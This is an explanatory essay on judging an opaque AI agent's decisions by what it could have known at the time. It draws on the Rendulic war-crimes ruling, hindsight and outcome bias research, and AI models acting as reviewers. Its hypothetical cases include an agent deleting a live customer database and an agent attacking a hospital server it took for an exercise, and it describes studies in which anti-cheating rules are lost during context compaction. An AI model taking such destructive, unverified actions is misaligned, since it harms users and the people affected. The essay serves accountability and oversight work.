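# Judging an opaque AI system's decision by what it could have known at the time

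## What does it mean to judge a decision by what could have been known?

People can judge a decision ex post, by how it turned out, or ex ante, by the information available when it was made, regardless of the result. Courts often apply the ex ante standard to soldiers, police officers and doctors, reasoning that nobody can act on facts they had no way of having. The standard is hard to apply to a person and harder to apply to an opaque model, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose outputs people can observe but whose reasons for them they cannot determine by inspecting its workings.

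### The Rendulic case

A famous statement of the standard comes from a war crimes trial. In September 1944 Finland, until then Germany's ally, made peace with the Soviet Union and gave German troops fourteen days to leave. General Lothar Rendulic, who commanded the German army in northern Finland, withdrew it into the Norwegian province of Finnmark. There his troops forced out the population and destroyed the houses, bridges, roads and ports. Rendulic said he had expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They crossed into Norway but stopped near the Tana River, and the large advance he said he feared never came.

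An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in 1947 and 1948, in the Hostage case. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it. According to *The Hostages Trial*, the law report in the Legal Tools database, the judges accepted that hindsight could well show no such necessity had existed, but they acquitted Rendulic on this charge. They wrote that they had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". He knew that the Soviets had good troops, open land routes and ships that could land men behind him. He had just lost about half his own strength when divisions were recalled to Germany, and cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. On those facts, the judges held, he "could honestly conclude that urgent military necessity warranted the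 decision made". The acquittal covered only Finnmark, and the same tribunal sentenced Rendulic to 20 years in prison, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

Many states have adopted what lawyers now call the Rendulic Rule. When Britain ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that governs attacks in war, it declared that commanders must decide on the basis of the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time" (ICRC, *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, 1998). Germany made a similar declaration and expressly ruled out hindsight. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) cited the German text in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial of a Bosnian Serb general over the siege of Sarajevo. It also pointed out that whether the treaty prohibits an attack depends on the harm the attacker *expects*, whatever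 harm follows.

Judging a decision by what could have been known at the time can count against a defendant as easily as for one. In one of the Sarajevo shellings, half of the victims turned out to be soldiers, which might have made the attack look better in hindsight. But the judges assessed it by what the attackers could expect when they planned it, which was excessive harm to civilians.

### Told, believed, or able to find out

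The phrase "as it appeared to the defendant" can refer to what other people had told the decision-maker, what the decision-maker believed, or what reasonable care would have revealed. These often differ. A general may have a report on his desk and not read it, or read it and not believe it, or have no report because he never sent out a patrol.

The tribunal in Rendulic's case focused on what he believed, and it may well have got that belief wrong. *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023), by Nobuo Hayashi, summarises studies of the trial from a book he co-edited. Historians who worked through the wartime documents found that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary, but not the burning of the whole region. That plan came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi governor of Norway, whose motives were largely political, and Hitler ordered it on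 28 October 1944. By late November Rendulic increasingly doubted that the Soviets would invade from the east. The prosecutors never pressed him on why he had not matched the destruction to the threat in each place. They also did not submit a record from May 1947 in which he had told Norwegian interrogators that the destruction did not appear necessary. The judges largely accepted his account of the military situation and did not work out what he knew, or could reasonably have known, at each place and date.

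Hayashi rightly does not think that this invalidates the rule, since a badly tried case can still produce a sound rule. But the case shows how heavily an honest-belief test depends on evidence of what the decision-maker believed, and how easily a court can accept a story they put together afterwards.

The same judges, on the same day, were much harsher with two of Rendulic's fellow defendants. Wilhelm List and Walter Kuntze had each held supreme command in the Balkans while their troops shot thousands of civilians in reprisals. Several of the generals argued that reports of such things had never come to their attention. The tribunal rejected this defense, noting that the generals had telephone, telegraph, radio and couriers, and that reports came in daily (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for NMT 7*, 1948). It held that a commander could not ordinarily deny knowing what was in reports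 sent to his own headquarters, and that he had to ask for better reports if they were plainly incomplete. When Kuntze claimed never to have heard that his forces were interning Jews and Gypsies, the tribunal answered that he could not escape punishment "because he did not know that which he is obliged to know". List and Kuntze both received life sentences.

Lawyers distinguish *actual knowledge*, which is what a person knew, from *constructive knowledge*, which is what the law treats a person as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. The two require different proof. To show that a commander knew of crimes, a prosecutor can produce evidence that someone told him. To show that he should have known, the prosecutor can produce evidence that he had the means to find out and did not use them. The Case Matrix Network uses this distinction in its guide to proving such cases.

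The law usually decides whether someone took reasonable care by comparing their conduct with what a fictional "reasonable person" would have done in the same circumstances. An English court explained why in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had stacked his hay so badly that it was liable to catch fire, and his neighbours warned him for five weeks before it caught fire and burned down his landlord's cottages. His lawyer argued that Menlove was not very intelligent and had acted to the best of his own judgment. The court replied that a standard fitted to each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

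The modern law of war has moved the same way. An honest error was enough to excuse Rendulic, but today, on Hayashi's account, a commander's error must also be reasonable, and a commander who fails to check information he could have checked is not acting reasonably. The ICTY's standard is a reasonably well-informed person in the actual attacker's position who makes reasonable use of the information at hand. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) notes that the 2023 revision of the US Department of Defense's law of war manual still refers to "available" information, where the commentator would write "reasonably available". On its own, "available" might cover only what had already reached the commander, though the manual partly makes up for this with a separate duty to take feasible steps to verify a target.

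Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, disputes the added requirement. In the Lieber Institute's *Judging Battlefield Conduct* (2025), he argues that reasonableness is a poor test for combat because commanders do not control the conditions they decide in, outside reviewers rarely see the secret intelligence behind an attack, and most reviewers know little about tactics. He wants reviewers to defer to commanders unless objective evidence establishes systematic violations. The first two objections depend on the circumstances of war and are much weaker where a reviewer has the full record and plenty of time. The third applies better to AI. A reviewer has to know something about commanding to say what a reasonable commander would have done, and very few people can say with confidence what a reasonable AI model would have done.

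### Good decisions with bad outcomes

If the quality of a decision depends only on the information available and the care taken, then good and bad decisions can each turn out well or badly. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's chart, asks about allergies, finds no sign of one and gives penicillin. That is a good decision whether the patient recovers or has a first and fatal reaction. Now suppose the doctor gives the drug without opening the chart, where a colleague has noted a severe allergy. That decision is equally bad whether the patient reacts and dies or the allergy has faded since childhood and the patient recovers. If the patient recovers, quite possibly nobody will ever look into the decision.

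Ex ante judgment groups decisions by how carefully they were made, while ex post judgment groups them by how they turned out. Reviewers who mean to judge ex ante often end up judging ex post because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it.

The Finnmark case fits a different combination depending on whose account one accepts. In the tribunal's view, Rendulic honestly but mistakenly believed that the devastation was necessary, and it did great harm for nothing. If the historians are right, he did not believe it was necessary. Hayashi adds that if the Soviets had advanced after all, the scorched earth would have slowed them, and a decision made for bad reasons would have looked like foresight.

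Two reviewers can agree completely on what a decision-maker knew and still reach different verdicts, because one sets a stricter standard for a good decision. The Nuremberg judges allowed that Rendulic's conclusion might have been faulty and held only that it was not criminal. A negligence court requires more than honesty, and a hospital that wants to improve its practice may require more still.

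### A moment or a span

"At the time" can mean an instant or the hours that led up to it. US courts have had to choose between these readings in cases about police use of force. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that force must be objectively reasonable, and that courts should weigh all the circumstances and judge it from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Some lower courts then narrowed this to a "moment-of-threat" rule, which considered only the instant in which the officer perceived the danger.

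The rule came before the Court in a case about a traffic stop. *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026) recounts that in April 2016 the officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes, aged 24, in Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to pull away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots, killing Barnes. Lexipol's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects 5th Circuit's 'Moment-of-Threat' Rule* explains that the appeals court considered only the two seconds in which Felix was clinging to the moving car, and left out his decision to jump onto it. During those two seconds, almost anyone in Felix's position would have feared for their life.

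In *Barnes v. Felix* (May 2025), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the approach of judging an officer's use of force only by the moment of threat. The inquiry into the circumstances "has no time limit", according to the Court's official summary. The final moment will often matter most, but earlier events can help either side, because they can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or harmless to a reasonable officer. The justices did not decide whether, or how, it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself.

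Judging a longer span takes in the decision-maker's own earlier choices, including those that determined what he could later know. This does not rely on hindsight, because everything in the span still happened before the shot. The longer span is directly relevant to AI systems, which now often work through long tasks alone and may take hundreds of steps before a single fatal command.

### How a language model reaches a decision

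Hayashi closes by asking what it will mean for information to have been available to a decision-maker, "human or otherwise". For a language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and software agents, an answer has to start with how the model works.

A language model takes in text and produces more text, using a very large collection of numbers called *weights*. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output comes closer to example text or earns better scores on practice tasks. After that, the weights normally stay the same from one use to the next. The model's general knowledge is stored in them, such as what a database is or how people usually name a test server. Everything specific to the current case comes from the *context*, which is the text, images and tool results that the model receives for one decision, together with its own earlier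 output. If a user mentioned something yesterday and it is not in today's context, the model cannot use it in today's decision.

The model produces its text in small steps. Software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights. The numbers that the model computes along the way, for this particular input, are its *internal state*, or activations. At the end the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

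p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the context and starts again.

Suppose an agent tidying up a server has only two possible continuations, "delete", with a score of 2, and "ask", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, it will delete about 88 times in 100 and ask the other 12. At a temperature of 0.5, it will delete about 98 times in 100. Real decisions run over many tokens, but each is still one draw from a range of things the model might have done with identical information.

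A model also acts by writing. It writes a command in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result is added to the context. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer or act. This *chain of thought* becomes part of the context, so it can affect what the model writes next. If the context exceeds its limit during a long task, the software replaces it with a summary so the model can keep working. This step is called compaction, and the summary may omit details such as a warning the model read hours earlier.

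### What opacity takes away

A model's decision is easier to review than a general's in one respect. The Nuremberg judges had to infer from couriers and telegraph lines which reports had reached whom. If someone saved the model's context, a reviewer can read the exact text the model was given.

What the model believed is harder to establish. A model can be opaque even to a developer who has every weight and can record every activation, because the developer may still be unable to find where the model identified the server as a test machine. Researchers can decode parts of the internal state, but nobody can read all of it directly.

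Courts use testimony to work out what a human being believed. Witnesses often deceive others and sometimes themselves, as Rendulic probably did, but a court can confront them with documents, catch them in contradictions and draw on a lifetime's experience of how people behave. Rendulic denied that his forces had ever taken Finnish hostages. In their closing speech, transcribed by the Nuremberg Trials Project (1948), the prosecutors told the tribunal that papers produced during his cross-examination had completely disproved this denial. His lie, if it was one, helped the judges assess the rest of his evidence.

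Anyone can question a model too, and it will usually answer fluently. But it produces the answer by the same procedure as every other output, now with a context that contains the question and very often the news of what went wrong. Nothing guarantees that the explanation draws on whatever produced the original decision. Cross-examination can expose inconsistencies, but a model's inconsistencies are much harder to interpret because they may only reflect another sample from the same probabilities.

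The chain of thought looks more promising, because the model writes it before it acts. It is more like the war diaries that German units kept at the time than like testimony. The Nuremberg judges relied heavily on those diaries and treated entries that hurt the defendants as close to confessions. But the generals said some entries were false, because officers had inflated the number of reprisals to satisfy superiors who wanted harsh measures. The Nuremberg Trials Project's transcript shows that the judges were willing to believe this of a particular entry if other evidence supported it. Even a record made at the time can be written for an audience, so a model's written reasoning needs the same kind of outside check before it can be used as evidence of why the model acted as it did.

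Constructive knowledge partly avoids the need to establish what a decision-maker actually knew. List and Kuntze could not plead ignorance of their own reports, so the tribunal did not have to determine whether they had taken them in. A reviewer might likewise hold a model responsible for knowing everything in its context, whether or not the model made use of it. But someone would still have to decide how much a careful reader would have drawn from the material, and whether that reader should be a person or another model.

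A review of a model's decision must therefore establish what information reached the model, how the model interpreted it, and whether that interpretation was reasonable.

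## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgment?

Most reviewers know how a case ended before they start reviewing it, because people rarely investigate decisions that turned out well. That knowledge can distort their judgment through hindsight bias and *outcome bias*. Outcome bias makes people rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the odds were. Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helps.

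### Hindsight bias

This research began with Fischhoff's experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, but Fischhoff gave different students different endings, so most of them read a false one. All the students then estimated, from the account, how likely each of four endings had been.

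Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had just read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events, and in all 24 comparisons people rated an ending as more likely when they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who were given no ending rated this fact's importance at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while students who thought the British had won rated it at 5.8. Someone reading an AI agent's log faces the same danger on a larger scale. Once they know that a server was real, the two lines in ten thousand that suggested it was real will stand out.

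Fischhoff then told new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points. He asked others to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not read any ending, and the gain was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8. The guessing task is the closest to a reviewer's job of judging how things looked to somebody else. Its result also can't be defended as reasonable learning from the outcome. A reader who learns that the Gurkhas won may have learned something real about mountain warfare and may be right to revise the odds, but that is no reason to think that people who never heard the news would have revised them too.

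Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists three under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect with 890 participants, finding a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. The atlas also lists a failure by Pinto in 2024, but its wording is so close to Seda's that the two may report the same data. The bias has support beyond this one design. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also called *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers that deal with it, in fields from medical diagnosis to auditing. Its size in any particular setting is much less certain.

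### Outcome bias

Someone could avoid hindsight bias and still judge a decision unfairly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed this by telling people the exact odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

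Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count in such ratings. Seven said no, but all seven showed the bias. Four of the eight were sure they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something more. To rule that out, the researchers switched to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the gambler can know only the odds. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. People rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a new scale from −30 to 30.

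*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people and found the bias again, including among those who said outcomes should not count.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, however. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often does not know what the decision-maker knew, so a disaster may be a reasonable clue that the decision-maker had seen warnings or had not looked for any. *Hindsight Evidence*, a Columbia Law Review article, argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when to admit such clues and handle them in a "scattershot fashion".

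With an AI model, the strength of this argument depends on the records. A bad result may be one of the few clues to what was in the context if nobody saved it, but a reviewer who has the whole context learns nothing more from the result about what reached the model. The result might still hint at how the model interpreted the material, though a single action is weak evidence of that, and rerunning the model from the same point would provide better evidence.

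### The same precaution before and after a flood

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether a trial, with its rules of evidence and a judge to explain the law, corrects these errors. In the study, 76 Stanford students watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a drawbridge built by the city of Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator there through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million.

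Some students acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors and learned that the city had decided not to hire the operator, that a barge had then lodged under the bridge, and that the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence to both groups.

Both groups also applied the same legal test, which American lawyers call the Hand formula. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. Here the precaution was worth taking only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%, so the students only had to estimate that chance.

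Only 24% of the committee members wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so. The judge had warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of the jurors who heard it found against the city, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

The students decided alone, without the discussion a real jury would have, and a trial may make people more inclined to blame someone. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that the committee may have been the group that judged wrongly, because people may underrate dangers that have not happened yet. That does little to help a defendant, because the law is supposed to judge the city by what looked reasonable beforehand, and three quarters of the people who judged the risk beforehand would have done what the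 city did.

### Do machines get the same allowance?

In all these studies, people judged other people. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave 5,904 people in the United States short stories in which something went wrong or right. They randomly assigned each person to read that either a human or a machine had acted, and kept the rest of the story the same. The project included more than 80 experiments.

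One of the stories is almost a pure test of outcome bias. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker can save half of them for certain, or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. Both options have an expected 5,000 survivors, so neither is better on that measure. The decision-maker tries to save everyone, and the evacuation fails. Across stories of this kind, people judged machines that took a risk and failed more harshly than humans who did the same.

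Overall, Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. People judged humans more harshly than machines for biased hiring and plagiarism, where it is easy to suspect a bad motive. They judge machines more harshly for accidents, because they readily excuse a human who meant no harm and are slower to excuse a machine. Ex ante judgment matters most for accidents, so a model that makes an honest mistake will probably benefit less from that standard than a person would.

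Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, looked for the reason. They thought it might lie in how much of a mind people believe a machine has. They asked people in Britain to judge nine actions by "Alice", and kept 625 valid sets of answers. For some readers Alice was a human. For others she was a machine, and the description varied in how much *agency* it gave her (the ability to plan and act) and how much *experience* (the ability to feel). Readers rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was. The researchers then fitted equations that predict wrongness (W) from harm (H) and intention (I), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

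human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

high-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

For a terrible accident that nobody intended (H = 1, I = 0), the predicted wrongness is about 0.37 for a human, 0.58 for a low-agency machine and 0.41 for a high-agency one. Describing the machine as able to plan removes most of the gap between it and the human. Describing it as able to feel had no reliable effect.

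The participants were reacting to a few sentences about imaginary events, and the differences between humans and machines were smaller than in the earlier experiments. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that a company's press office could change how harshly people judge a system by describing it differently. Two reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same log if one reads that "the agent planned an intrusion" and the other reads that "the software ran a scan".

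Judging a machine by its results makes some sense. People usually cannot see what information it had, and by Baron and Hershey's argument, they may rely on the outcome when they know little else. This justification is much weaker for a reviewer who has the full context.

### AI models as reviewers

Agents produce far more logs than people can read, so developers increasingly have other models check them. The evidence so far suggests that these models don't judge more fairly than people, even though they have no reputation to protect and no sympathy for the victims. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that when Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility in 2024, using language models, the effects were much larger than in people. Researchers who test models as graders also warn that a grader may check only whether the final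 result is correct and overlook bad reasoning behind it, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists among the known biases of model judges.

Nakayashiki's own experiment is about agents that learn from experience. Many agents now write themselves a short lesson after each task and read it before the next one. Nakayashiki made up 256 routine jobs, such as sending invoices. Each came with two tools and a log of how often each tool had worked. The better tool had worked at least 80% of the time and the worse one at most 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. A model read about this run and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

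The log was long enough that one more failure could not change which tool was the better bet. The session chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time after reading an irrelevant note and 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from the unlucky run. Most of the effect came from jobs where the log did not include a statement that failures were independent, so switching tools could be justified by the possibility of a new fault. The effect was clear in six of the eleven models and below 10 percentage points in the other five, all from Anthropic or OpenAI.

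The prompts were part of the problem. The lesson-writing method used one prompt after a success and another after a failure, and the failure prompt included a request for recovery procedures, which implied that something needed fixing. When Nakayashiki added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, the worse tool's share fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a single prompt for both outcomes that also allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. That version changed two things at once, so it is unclear which helped. Still, people conducting an incident review usually start with the same presumption as the failure prompt, because they have been commissioned to find out what went wrong.

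Writing a lesson is a different task from judging another model's conduct, so the effect may not be the same size. But a reviewer that can't tell bad luck from a bad choice of tool, even when it has the success rates, should not be trusted with a harder case unless someone has tested it on cases where the right answer is known.

### What helps

Effort and good intentions do not prevent hindsight bias. In the earlier research that Kamin and Rachlinski survey, experimenters urged people to try harder, rewarded them for unbiased answers and told them about the bias, all without success. Expertise does not reliably protect against it either. Roese and Vohs report that one pooled analysis found less bias in experts, but a later one, with more studies and a stricter definition of an expert, found no relation between expertise and bias.

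Roese and Vohs do find good evidence for one mental exercise, explaining how things could have turned out otherwise. In a 1988 experiment, physicians who had to give a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias than those who did not, though they still showed some. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who struggle to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable. The Duluth jurors were told to imagine alternatives but did not have to write any down, which may be why the instructions failed.

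**Hiding the outcome** is more reliable, because a reviewer who never learns it doesn't have to ignore it. Such a reviewer is in the same position as the Duluth planning committee. Courts have trouble hiding the outcome because jurors can tell from the lawsuit itself that something went wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the harm. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but that it is very impractical.

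Hiding the outcome from reviewers is much easier with a model, because an investigator can cut the log just before the critical command and ask them what a careful decision-maker would do next. The investigator has to keep everything before the cut, since a selection made by someone who knows the outcome can reveal it. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) followed a model's diagnoses in 181 medical cases along two paths through the evidence, one in foresight and one in hindsight. After three requests for evidence, the model's probability for the reference diagnosis had risen by 30 percentage points on the hindsight path and by 7.5 on the foresight path.

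Reviewers who aren't told the outcome may still guess it. If a company's incident team gives them a single log that stops just before a command, they will assume the command did damage. Investigators can address this by mixing in matched cases, in which a model made a similar decision and nothing bad happened, and having reviewers grade all the cases without knowing which is which. The matched cases can come from ordinary records or from resampling. If reviewers condemn the harmless cases as often as the harmful one, the fault probably lies in how the model generally behaves, with bad luck explaining why it caused harm this time.

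Seeing a matched case with the opposite outcome seems to keep people's judgments consistent, but the evidence for this is indirect. Baron and Hershey's students each saw both the success and the failure version of a decision, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it. In Aiyer and colleagues' replication, each person saw only one version, and the bias looked larger, although the two effect sizes are not strictly comparable.

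Reviewers can also **set the standard before they open the file**, but the Duluth experiment suggests that this will not be enough if the standard leaves too much open. The jurors heard about the 10% threshold only after the testimony, but hearing it earlier would probably not have helped much, because the bias affected the one number they had to supply themselves. Fischhoff's students also changed their minds about which facts were important once they knew the outcome. A useful standard would therefore specify in advance what counts as a warning and what the model should do about it. For instance, it could require an agent to stop and ask if it meets an internet address outside the range it was given. Neither experiment tested such a standard, so this is an inference from what went wrong in them.

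Another remedy is to **record forecasts at the time of the decision**, because people cannot reliably remember their own. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

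A developer could have an agent record, before any risky step, how likely it thinks the target is to be real. Later information cannot change that number. But the question becomes part of the context and may make the agent more careful, so the developer would have to ask it every time, not only in tests. The number may also poorly reflect what drove the action. *From Hindsight to Foresight* cautions that its probabilities, which came from asking the model, are not direct observations of what the model believed.

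### Reviewers trained after the event

Hiding the outcome fails if the reviewer already knows it, and a newer model acting as reviewer may have learned it in training. Suppose an agent attacks a server in March, believing it is part of an exercise, and newspapers report in April that the server belonged to a hospital. A model trained that summer may well have those reports in its training data. Even if investigators remove the outcome from the log, a server name or an odd error message may be enough for the model to recall it. If the model then finds that the signs were obvious, nobody can tell whether it found them in the log or remembered them from the news.

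Changing the names solves only part of the problem. The newer model would also have learned from the same news that exercises sometimes reach real machines, so it might treat an ambiguous address as suspicious when the earlier model had little reason to. A doctor who trained after the discovery of a drug's side effect has the same problem when asked whether an older colleague should have expected it. Telling the newer model to disregard what it learned later is unlikely to be enough, since such instructions did little for Fischhoff's students and Nakayashiki's models improved only partially.

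A better reviewer is a model whose training data end before the event and which has no web access. The model that made the decision meets the first condition, but it is likely to miss what it missed the first time, so a model of the same age from another developer is preferable. However, older models are usually weaker reviewers, and developers eventually withdraw them.

If only a newer model is available, investigators can at least show it the shortened log and ask what happened next. If the model names the hospital, they should not use it. If it does not, they still cannot be sure that its judgment would be free of outcome knowledge, because such knowledge can affect judges without their being able to report it. This happened to the four students who were certain they had ignored the outcome.

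## What could the model have known, and by whose standard?

Hiding the outcome from reviewers removes one source of unfairness, but they still need something to measure the decision against. They have to establish the model's *information set*, which is everything it had to go on when it decided. They also have to choose a *reference decision-maker*, the person or model whose conduct, given the same information, is the standard. Reviewers working from the same log can reach opposite verdicts if they use different standards.

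### What belongs in the information set

Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's old databases. It comes to one named "orders_copy", takes it for a test copy and deletes it, but customers are still placing orders through it. Four facts could have warned the agent. A file listing the agent had printed earlier showed that the database had grown overnight. The user had told it that morning not to touch anything the billing team used, which included this database. Its training data contained a manual explaining that this brand of software adds "_copy" to the names of some live databases. And one query would have shown that the last order had come in a minute earlier.

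The file listing is the easy case because it was in the context. It belongs in the information set whether or not it affected what the model did. The operator's standing instructions, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the model's own earlier reasoning belong there too. The set excludes anything the developer or the user knew but never passed on.

It is harder to tell whether the model could have known the user's instruction, because compaction may have removed it from the information set before the deletion. Such losses are common. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions of this kind in long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average, although one model kept up to 98% in its best setting. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming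 task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

This does not necessarily clear the agent, because in most agent software the model writes its own summary. It does so while the instruction is still in the context, so a reviewer can judge the summary as an earlier decision, based on the information available then. If the software used a different model to write the summary, or cut the oldest messages, the agent had no part in losing the instruction. Some software also saves the full history to a file and tells the agent where to find it, so the agent can still look up the instruction. When Salle and colleagues tried this, no model's task scores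 improved, and one model's score at replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Models often fail to produce facts stored in their weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Letting the models reason first cut the failures to 11–12%. To test whether a model has learned a fact it fails to produce, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the right answer and lets the model complete it. The experiment also supplies wrong first tokens of the same type and similar probability, to rule out models that would complete any plausible opening.

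It would be reasonable to treat a fact from training as something the model could have known if the model reliably gives it in reply to a neutral question, perhaps after some reasoning. A fact that the model gives only after a hint was not really available to it. Reasoning recovered more than half of the failed recalls, so an agent that deletes a database without any reasoning has skipped an easy way to recall what it knows.

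The query result was never in the information set, but the agent could easily have obtained it. The law often treats people as knowing such facts (constructive knowledge), and it increasingly expects them to use machines to find them. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), courts compare a company director with a reasonable director who had the same information systems. In the cases of the Australian companies Westpac and Crown, the lack of adequate automated monitoring was itself the offence. *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026) reports that a British legal taskforce now says a professional can fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI.

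An agent with a web browser can easily access much of the world's published knowledge, so it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for everything it could have looked up. A reviewer has to work out which checks were worth making.

### A test for decisions and checks

Decision theory offers a way to do this. Let I be the information set, and let loss(a) be the harm or cost that follows from an action a. The best achievable expected loss is

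L*(I) = min over actions a of E[loss(a) | I]

To find it, take each possible action, multiply the loss in each possible situation by the probability of that situation given I, and add up the results. L*(I) is the smallest of these totals. The fault in the action the agent chose is the amount by which it exceeds this minimum:

fault(a) = E[loss(a) | I] − L*(I)

What actually happened appears in neither formula. A third formula covers checks. If X is what a check would reveal, the agent owed the check when

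L*(I) − E[L*(I, X)] > cost of the check

In words, a check is owed if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the database is a test copy. Deleting a real database would be a loss of 1,000 units, stopping with the job unfinished would be a loss of 10, and running a query that reliably shows which kind it is would be a loss of 1.

| Action | If it is a test copy (95%) | If it is real (5%) | Expected loss |
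|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Check, then delete or stop | 1 | 11 | 1.5 |

If no check is possible, the agent should stop, and the fault in deleting is 40. If the query is available, the fault in deleting rises to 48.5. Deleting was therefore wrong even in the 95% of cases where nothing happens. Stopping without running the query is also a fault, but only of 8.5, so the test counts excessive caution as well as recklessness. If the database was real, the deletion was an *avoidable error*, meaning one that the information set gave enough evidence to prevent. The agent only had to see that a 5% chance was too high, even without knowing that the database was real.

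The agent would have to be about 99.9% sure that the database isn't real before it could reasonably delete it without checking. If p is the probability that the database is real, the expected loss is 1,000p from deleting and 1 + 10p from checking first, so checking is better than deleting whenever p is above roughly 0.1%. If p is above 90%, the agent may as well stop without checking.

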